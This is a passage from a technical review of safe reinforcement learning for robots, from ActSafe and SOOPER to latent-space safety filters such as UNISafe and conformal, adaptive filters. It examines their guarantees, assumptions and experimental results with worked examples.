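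ActSafe can enlarge the safe set further by reducing the pessimistic cost of policies already in it. For a fixed number of episodes, it therefore ignores the task and runs the policy with the most epistemic uncertainty along its path:

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}_n}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n}\ \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \|\sigma_{n-1}(s_t, \pi(s_t))\|,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_n$ is the current safe set and $\sigma_{n-1}$ the model's epistemic uncertainty. Among the three routes, this rule would favour the edge of the wet floor. ActSafe then switches to seeking reward within the enlarged set. In the theoretical version, it chooses the policy with the highest return under its least favourable plausible model.

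### What Theorem 4.8 guarantees

In Theorem 4.8, As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the policy in every episode has an expected cost within the budget. After $n^*$ episodes, the chosen policy's return is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the reachable set. This set contains the policies that $H$ enlargements could add, with a safety margin of $\varepsilon$. It may not contain the best safe policy overall, because unsafe policies may lie between that policy and the seed.

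The theorem assumes the following:

- The true dynamics and the cost function are Lipschitz, and every policy is continuous.
- The noise is Gaussian, independent from step to step and equally large everywhere.
- The dynamics have a bounded norm in the space of functions defined by a kernel, the function that says how similar two inputs are. The bound limits how irregular the dynamics can be, which allows a Gaussian process to give valid error bounds.
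- The agent starts with at least one safe policy.
- The agent observes the full state and knows the reward and cost functions.

The assumption of Lipschitz dynamics is already hard to justify for a robot that bumps into objects, because a tiny difference in position can determine whether it hits a box.

The number of episodes $n^*$ is the smallest that satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{(H+1)\,T^6\,C^4}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{d_s\,\sigma_0^2}{\ln(1 + \sigma_0^2/\sigma^2)}.$$

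Here $\gamma_{n^*}$ is the most information the agent could gain about the dynamics in $n^*$ episodes, $\beta_{n^*}$ sets the width of the error bounds, $d_s$ is the number of state dimensions, and $\sigma_0$ reflects the initial uncertainty. $C$ grows with the number of dimensions and the largest possible reward or cost.

The sixth power of $T$ arises because the bound on the error in a policy's predicted cost is proportional to $T^3/\sqrt{n}$. One factor of $T$ comes from the effect a mistake at one step can have on the cost of the rest of the episode, and the other two come from bounding the total uncertainty along an episode. To bring the error below $\varepsilon$, $n$ must grow in proportion to $T^6/\varepsilon^2$. Doubling the horizon multiplies the term by $2^6 = 64$, and going from 10 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by $10^{12}$.

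The theorem shows that safe exploration can succeed in a finite number of episodes, but its bound is too large to be a useful estimate of how many, even for small problems. With four state dimensions, one enlargement, episodes of 10 steps and every other constant set to 1, the right-hand side is about 900 million, and the required number of episodes is that figure times $\gamma_{n^*}\beta_{n^*}^4$. The agent in the pendulum experiment explored for only ten episodes, though its planner replaced the exact safe set with a large penalty for exceeding the budget.

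### What lapses with camera images

For images, ActSafe replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of RSSMs and treats its members as the only plausible models. As with LAMBDA, the pessimistic cost may therefore be lower than the true cost. The agent must also infer the state from images and predict rewards and costs that the theorem assumes are known.

The image version adds a penalty to each predicted cost in proportion to the ensemble's disagreement, rather than searching for the worst plausible model. If the models were calibrated, a large enough penalty would make the penalized cost an upper bound on the true cost, but As and colleagues tune the penalty's weight as a hyperparameter.

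The paper also drops the distance rule and accepts any policy whose pessimistic cost is within the budget. It describes the resulting set as a subset of the original safe set, but this doesn't follow from the definitions. A policy unlike any earlier one may fail the distance rule but still have a pessimistic cost within the budget. Such a policy is still safe if the plausible models include the true model.

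Instead of starting from a safe seed, the agent collects data during a warm-up of 200,000 steps (equivalent to 200 episodes) in which it doesn't have to respect the limit. As and colleagues compare this to collecting data under supervision, and argue that safety is impractical with a randomly initialised network and no other prior knowledge. After the warm-up, LBSGD keeps the policy away from the predicted limit, but it assumes unbiased estimates of reward, cost and their gradients, which a learned model does not provide.

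As a result, the image version has only experimental support. It does not guarantee that every episode stays within the budget, that the policy is near-optimal, or even that each update respects the *predicted* limit.

### ActSafe's results from images

As and colleagues compared ActSafe with LAMBDA, CPO and SafeDreamer's BSRP-Lag on three Safety Gym tasks, with ten training runs of 5 million steps. All methods had the same warm-up, which made up 4% of the data. ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than the others on all three tasks, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. An agent that always stayed within the budget of 25 per episode could still accumulate 125,000 units of cost over 5,000 episodes.

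BSRP-Lag generally earned less reward than LAMBDA here and was less safe, whereas Huang, Ji and colleagues had found that it earned about the same reward at a far lower safety cost. The two comparisons used different cost budgets (25 here and 2 in the SafeDreamer paper), and As and colleagues also gave all the model-based methods the same number of training updates per environment step. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the setup. ActSafe used the older version of the RSSM, so a better world model doesn't explain its advantage over BSRP-Lag.

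Sparse-reward versions of the same tasks tested exploration. In the button task, for example, the robot earned a reward only within 0.1 units of the button. ActSafe did much better on all three tasks than a variant that optimized only for reward, but it exceeded the budget once, in the goal task.

On cartpole with sparse rewards, where the cart has to stay near the centre, the safety limit made exploration more efficient. After 1 million steps of pure exploration, ActSafe had learned enough to solve the task. OPAX, which seeks information without a safety limit, had not, but it succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the limit left ActSafe a smaller region to explore, and the rewards were inside it. A limit would make exploration less efficient if the useful experience lay outside the permitted region.

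In one of two ablations that help explain ActSafe's safety, As and colleagues replaced the log barrier with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian but kept the warm-up. The agent earned slightly more reward but repeatedly exceeded the budget during training, which supports the view in the CERL paper that the optimiser matters.

The other ablation tested pessimism. The agent trained for 300,000 steps in one version of the goal task, then continued after the motors or the floor's damping changed. With both the barrier and pessimism, it adapted safely, though pessimism sometimes lowered the reward. Without them, it did not always adapt safely. Pessimism should matter most at the moment of the change, because the agent's model is wrong then.

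ActSafe also stayed within the budget with Safety Gym's four-legged robot, but again got somewhat less reward than LAMBDA. In another task, a simulated humanoid had to walk between poles using a third-person camera, while a ready-made controller handled its steps. With ActSafe, it hit poles or fell much less than with OPAX and made comparable progress.

### Exploring with a safe policy in reserve

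Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, criticise ActSafe's separate exploration stage for using time and computation on a policy unrelated to the task. They add that ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy's return, so returns during exploration can be arbitrarily poor. Their algorithm, SOOPER, explores while learning the task by adding a bonus for epistemic uncertainty to the task reward.

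SOOPER also makes more use of its safe starting policy, the prior. It keeps the prior available throughout training, and the learned policy acts at step $t$ only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d.$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q_c$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior. Ignoring the discount, suppose the car has already incurred a cost of 12 out of a budget of 25. If $Q_c$ is 9, the total is 21, so the car takes the proposed action. If $Q_c$ is 15, the total is 27, so the prior chooses the action instead.

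In the learned model, SOOPER ends an imagined rollout wherever the prior policy would have to take over, and gives the agent a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can do better than the prior policy, and it can be trained without a multiplier or a barrier. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on cartpole and a simulated race car.

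Under assumptions much like ActSafe's, they prove that every episode stays within the budget with high probability. They also bound the regret, the total return lost over $N$ episodes compared with the best safe policy, by a multiple of $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The resulting bound on the average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which holds for very smooth dynamics but not for every kernel.

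SOOPER has the most direct evidence from hardware. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions per second. SOOPER's prior was trained in a physics simulator. Wendl and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning, and the final reward was about twice the prior's. In a second experiment, SOOPER safely improved on a prior trained on 25,000 recorded real transitions. The car's position came from a motion-capture system, so neither experiment shows that the method would work from camera images.

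One experiment used images, in a simulated cartpole task. The agent received three consecutive greyscale frames of 64×64 pixels, stayed within its safety limit and came close to the best possible reward. Its encoder came from a policy already trained on the same task with slightly different dynamics, so the agent did not have to learn which visual features mattered while staying safe.

In their position paper on model uncertainty, Frauenknecht and colleagues describe another hardware experiment, in which a small unicycle robot with an uncertainty-aware model learned to race from 11 minutes of real interaction and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. The result does not show how safely the robot learned. They also call uncertainty estimation for latent-space models underexplored.

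The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) trained four model-free methods on 64×64 images, and its results suggest that images make learning much harder. In five of its eight environments, none of the methods learned a meaningful policy, not even the one without a safety limit. In the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than when trained on measured states, and still did not reliably stay within the limit.

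Preparing the training data in advance can also avoid dangerous exploration. *Pixels to Proofs* trains its detector of unsafe images on scenes that a simulator renders and labels, half of which violate the safety constraint. The agent can therefore learn to recognize violations without causing any, but someone has to know the constraint and be able to simulate it.

Other methods from 2026 check the learned policy's actions against both danger and model uncertainty. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which counts both crashes and entering regions where its ensemble is uncertain as failures. As data accumulate, the region where the ensemble is certain grows, and the agent can act more freely. On a simulated cartpole and a walking robot, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the alternatives,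 with at most one per run on cartpole. It needed initial data from the environment, and Eisele and colleagues consider it a limitation that the certain region grew slowly in the walker's 17-dimensional state space.

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) proposes UPSi, which starts from a safe controller and plans ahead so that every predicted outcome stays within the limits and in regions where the model is certain. On simulated pendulum, cartpole and drone tasks, UPSi broke the limits less often than an earlier neural-network filter that did not check for uncertainty, and it earned similar reward. The simplifications that made it practical also removed its formal guarantees. Both UPSi and Dyna-SAuR used measured states.

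## Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A safety filter leaves the agent's policy unchanged and checks each action just before the robot carries it out. If the filter predicts that the action would make failure unavoidable, it substitutes an action from a fallback policy. For a robot with a camera, the filter has to make that prediction from latent states. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a filter for failures that are easy to see but hard to write down as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

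### From visible failures to unavoidable ones

The filter starts with a failure classifier $\ell(z)$, where $z$ is the whole latent state. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes $\ell$ above zero for safe images and below zero for failures. $\ell$ then serves as a safety margin. For the bag experiment, Nakamura and colleagues labelled 1,300 recordings by hand, including 150 in which someone steered the robot to cause a spill.

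A classifier alone reacts too late, because it recognises a spill only once the sweets are on the table. The filter therefore also learns a value function $V$ that satisfies the safety Bellman equation,

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the lowest margin that the robot will reach from now on if it does its best to stay safe. Suppose the car's margin is 0.6 now, and on its best route it will be 0.3 beside a hazard and 0.5 afterwards. Then $V = 0.3$. If the car is going too fast to miss the hazard, and the margin will drop to −0.5 whatever it does, then $V = -0.5$ even though nothing has gone wrong yet. In a sum of rewards, later safe steps could make up for the collision. In a minimum they can't.

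Nobody can solve this equation exactly for a latent state of several hundred numbers. Nakamura and colleagues approximate $V$ by reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts, using a discounted version that makes the learning converge:

$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ also limits how far ahead the filter can warn of a failure. If the margin stays at 1 until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps away, where $V = -1$, the equation gives a current value of $V = 1 - 2\gamma^n$. This is negative only if $\gamma^n > 1/2$, so the filter can warn up to 34 steps ahead with $\gamma = 0.98$ and about 6,900 with $\gamma = 0.9999$.

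At run time the filter predicts the latent state $z'$ that the proposed action would lead to and applies the rule

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(z') > \delta,\\ a_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the fallback policy picks the action with the highest predicted $V$, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for errors.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one recorded failure, $V$ was negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier reacted only at step 28, when they lay flat. Over 50 starting positions, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. On a simulated car with an obstacle, Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact answer on a grid. From 250 starts where a perfect controller stays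 safe, the image-based fallback stayed safe in 240, and a fallback trained on the true state stayed safe in 246.

### What the filter inherits from the model

The car's world model had learned from 2,000 recordings that covered every action. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the data, the filter classed states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a failure. They write that the filter can guarantee only a best effort to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

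Unlike that error, which made the filter too cautious, a false escape makes it too permissive. If the model wrongly predicts a jump out of the purple rectangle, $V$ is positive for states that lead into the rectangle, so the filter lets the car drive in. The maximum over actions makes this worse because, like a planner, it favors actions whose values the model overestimates. The fallback policy learns from the same predictions, so it can learn to use the false escape.

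### Treating uncertain transitions as failures

Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe to close this gap. It adds one number to the latent state, the epistemic uncertainty $u$ of the transition that led there, which it measures by the Jensen–Rényi divergence among an ensemble's predictions. The margin becomes

$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive constant. A transition with $u > \epsilon$ now counts as a failure, however harmless the predicted state looks. The jump out of the rectangle is such a transition if the ensemble disagrees about it. The Bellman equation carries the negative margin back to every state from which the car can't avoid that jump.

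UNISafe replaces the proposed action with a fallback action if the proposed action's uncertainty exceeds $\epsilon$ or if $V$ for the next state is too low. If the fallback action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks for help.

UNISafe sets $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, a method that turns scores on held-out data into a threshold with a known error rate. It scores each held-out trajectory by the 95th percentile of that trajectory's uncertainty values. With 99 held-out trajectories and an error rate of 5%, $\epsilon$ is the 95th smallest score, since $0.95 \times (99 + 1) = 95$. If a new trajectory comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the threshold 5% of the time.

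This limits false alarms on familiar data but not missed hazards, because the calibration set contains no unfamiliar examples. An ensemble whose members always agreed would meet the guarantee without ever raising an alarm. The false-alarm limit is also loose, because a trajectory of 100 steps can have five steps above the threshold and still count as familiar, and the filter would override the robot at each of those five steps. Seo and colleagues considered using each trajectory's maximum instead, but a few noisy values raised the threshold so much that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions.

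### A car, a stack of blocks and a game of Jenga

In the first car task, all 1,000 training recordings were safe, so only the ensemble's uncertainty could indicate where the failure region lay. Seo and colleagues compared the sign of $V$ with the exact solution. UNISafe correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. When they raised the threshold by 0.3, the true-negative rate (the share of unsafe states classified as unsafe) fell from 0.95 to 0.43. Lowering it by 0.3 did much less harm, with 85% of safe states still classified correctly. Performance in this task therefore depended heavily on calibration, even though the calibration guarantee doesn't concern unsafe states.

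In a second car task, with a round obstacle, Seo and colleagues varied the amount of data on failures. With no recordings of random driving, the filter that ignored uncertainty had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, and UNISafe had 0.84. With 50 recordings, the figures were 0.84 and 0.93. With 500, both were 0.97, so accounting for uncertainty no longer helped once the data covered the danger. In this task they also used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the map, which a robot with only a camera could not do.

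In the block-plucking task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each version ran from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Uncertainty-blind | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

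Seo and colleagues' claim that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate is true only if UNISafe includes the variant in the last row, which uses total instead of epistemic uncertainty. The version they recommend failed slightly more often, though the two-point gap could be due to chance. Its clear advantage was finishing the task far more often.

With a different policy, trained by imitation, the uncertainty-blind filter raised the failure rate to 51%, from 44% with no filter. UNISafe lowered the rate to 15% and left 28% of runs unfinished.

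In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 recordings, including 90 collapses, then replayed the actions from 50 trajectories that had brought the tower down. The tower still fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the uncertainty-blind filter. The blind filter had a higher switching threshold (0.2 against 0.05), which should have made it intervene sooner, but its values for unfamiliar actions were too high for this to help. Since every replay was heading for a collapse, the test could not measure unnecessary interventions. The replayed actions also didn't adapt to the filter's interventions, so the result doesn't show whether the robot could have finished the game.

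### Calibrating on hazards instead

A designer who has recordings of hazards can limit how often a safety filter misses them. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze with one movable block. Their filter gives each action a risk score and blocks those above a threshold. With 598 held-out hazards and a target miss rate of 2%, the threshold is the 11th lowest hazard score, since $0.02 \times (598 + 1)$ rounds down to 11. A new hazard from the same distribution then has at most a 2% chance of getting through.

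A filter that used the planner's latent state met the limit on average, letting through 1.8% of all hazards, but it let through 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The block was visible in the camera images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent state. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter's output was the same for both scenes in every pair. The filter also rejected 30% of safe actions, and the share of reachable goals that the planner reached fell from 72% to 39%.

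A separate encoder trained only on safety labels retained information about the block. With the same 2% level, its filter let through 2.9% of block hazards and rejected 16% of safe actions, and the planner again reached 72% of its goals. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed little. These results come from one maze and one world model, and the calibration used random actions instead of the planner's. The method also needs recorded hazards of the right kind, whereas UNISafe is meant for hazards that nobody has recorded.

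### Learning from errors as they happen

A threshold fixed in advance can't respond if the floor turns slippery. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a way to adjust it from the errors observed so far. At each step the method predicts a range for the next outcome, using the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors as its width, and then updates

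$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\lambda$ the step size. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, every miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which widens the next range, and every hit raises it by 0.01.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

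$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1\} + \lambda}{\lambda T},$$

whatever process generates the data. If $\alpha_1$ also starts at 0.2, this is $17/T$, so the method misses at most 37% of the time over 100 steps and 21.7% over 1,000. It keeps this promise partly by force. After enough misses, $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and the range becomes infinite, so the next outcome can't fall outside it. When Gibbs and Candès predicted stock-market volatility, their method stayed near its 90% target through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed threshold failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. But the guarantee covers how often the misses occur, not when, and a robot could have all of its misses beside the hazard.

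Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, used this rule to adjust the switching threshold of a latent safety filter. Their method, ACoFi, makes the filter more cautious when the value function has overrated recent actions. On a Safety Gymnasium car task with camera images, the car took 140 unsafe steps per 1,000 with a fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at its strictest setting. Both filters also greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi. The unsafe-step counts are based on the same learned value function, so they don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

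Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, object that ACoFi compares two estimates from the same value function. If the world model is wrong, the two can agree and both be wrong. Their own filter compares the world model with the camera. After each new image it computes

$$e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|,$$

the distance between the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted and the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the image. The adaptive rule turns the record of these errors into a radius $q_{t+1}$, and the filter looks for the worst value within that radius of the next predicted state:

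$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min\big\{V(z) : \|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le \min(q_{t+1},\, q_{\max})\big\}.$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter intervenes at 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the worst value is 0.3 and the action goes ahead. With a radius of 2, the worst value is 0 and the fallback takes over. The cap on the radius, $q_{\max}$, is set from held-out trajectories and keeps the search away from latent states that don't correspond to anything real. The filter starts each run at this cap because it has little evidence about its model, then shrinks the radius if the predictions prove accurate. It finds the worst value by gradient descent, which can miss the true minimum. A decision takes about 40 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as with the other filters.

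In one test of the car task, a slippery zone surrounded the obstacles, and the car moved 1.5 times as fast there as in training. UNISafe's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and the car crashed. A likely reason is that the ensemble's only inputs are the current latent state and the action, which were both familiar even though the action now had a different result. The error $e_t$ rose sharply when the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

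In a simulated task where an arm had to shelve a globe without toppling a vase, the new filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the world model's timing was disturbed or it was given old images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled, and the new filter completed the task most often. In 480 hardware trials, an arm threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. With a sudden, forceful throw, both UNISafe and the new filter rescued many replays that would otherwise have missed the bin. With images ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many as the best of the other filters.

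### What the two filters guarantee

UNISafe's guarantee concerns the calibration of one part, the uncertainty threshold. Cao and Bansal's Theorem 1 concerns how often the true latent state lies outside the region that their filter searched. With a probability of at least $1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}$, the share of such steps is at most

$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\} + \lambda}{\lambda T},$$

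where $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ are the error levels used to set the cap. In the hardware tests both were 0.25. For a run of ten seconds at 15 decisions per second, the theorem therefore says that, with a probability of at least 75%, the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56% of steps. This is too weak to protect a robot. The cap also brings back an assumption that the original adaptive method didn't need, namely that the new run resembles the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can break it.

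Neither guarantee limits the number of accidents, shows that $V$ is correct, or shows that the fallback works. Both Seo et al. and Cao and Bansal state that their filters do not formally guarantee overall safety.

### When the first error is the accident

UNISafe computes its uncertainty before the robot acts, so it can block the first entry into the purple rectangle if the ensemble disagrees about it. If the ensemble agrees, UNISafe's threshold stays the same whatever happens afterwards. Cao and Bansal's filter does become more conservative, but only after predictions fail, and they call it reactive. This worked on the slippery floor because the car began to slide while it was still some distance from the obstacle. If the model predicts every step well until the car enters the rectangle, the radius will still be small when the car enters.

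Even a visible warning may take several steps to have an effect. Suppose the filter has recorded 96 small errors, $\alpha_t$ is at its target of 0.2, and every error from now on is large. Under Cao and Bansal's settings, the quantile stays among the small errors until the fourth large error, when the radius jumps. At 15 decisions per second, four steps take 0.27 seconds. A car moving at 2 metres per second travels 53 centimetres in that time, more than the 50 centimetres it needed to stop in the earlier braking example. A larger step size would shorten the delay but make the radius fluctuate more.

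The two signals partly complement each other, so a robot could use both. One can rise for an unfamiliar action before its result is known, and the other can rise when a familiar action has an unexpected result. Neither would rise for a hazard that the encoder discards, or for the overheating wax, because the colour images did not show its temperature.

### The effect of long rollouts

Each filter also depends on imagined rollouts, because it learns $V$ and the fallback policy from them. UNISafe's rollouts ran for up to 20 steps in the car task and 30 in the arm tasks. Berger and colleagues found that during such rollouts, disagreement can return to normal, or never rise, while the model's error grows.

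UNISafe handles the first case fairly well because the Bellman equation takes a minimum over time. A single transition above the threshold keeps the value of that path negative, even if the ensemble's predictions agree at every later step. Its direct run-time check also covers only the next step from a new image, where disagreement was still informative. But if disagreement stays low throughout, UNISafe applies no penalty. $V$ is then trained on states that the real robot would not reach, and it will be too high if the familiar states towards which the rollouts drift are mostly safe.

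Cao and Bansal use observed prediction error instead of disagreement, but they measure it only one step at a time. Berger and colleagues found that one-step predictions were accurate from familiar states where long rollouts went wrong. The observed error, and therefore the radius, could stay small even if $V$ were too high throughout the region the filter searches.

How much this matters probably depends on the task. In the car task, 20-step rollouts produced a value function that agreed well with the exact solution. For the arm, the vase and the Jenga tower there is no exact solution to compare with, so an error in $V$ would appear only as a failure that the filter did not prevent.
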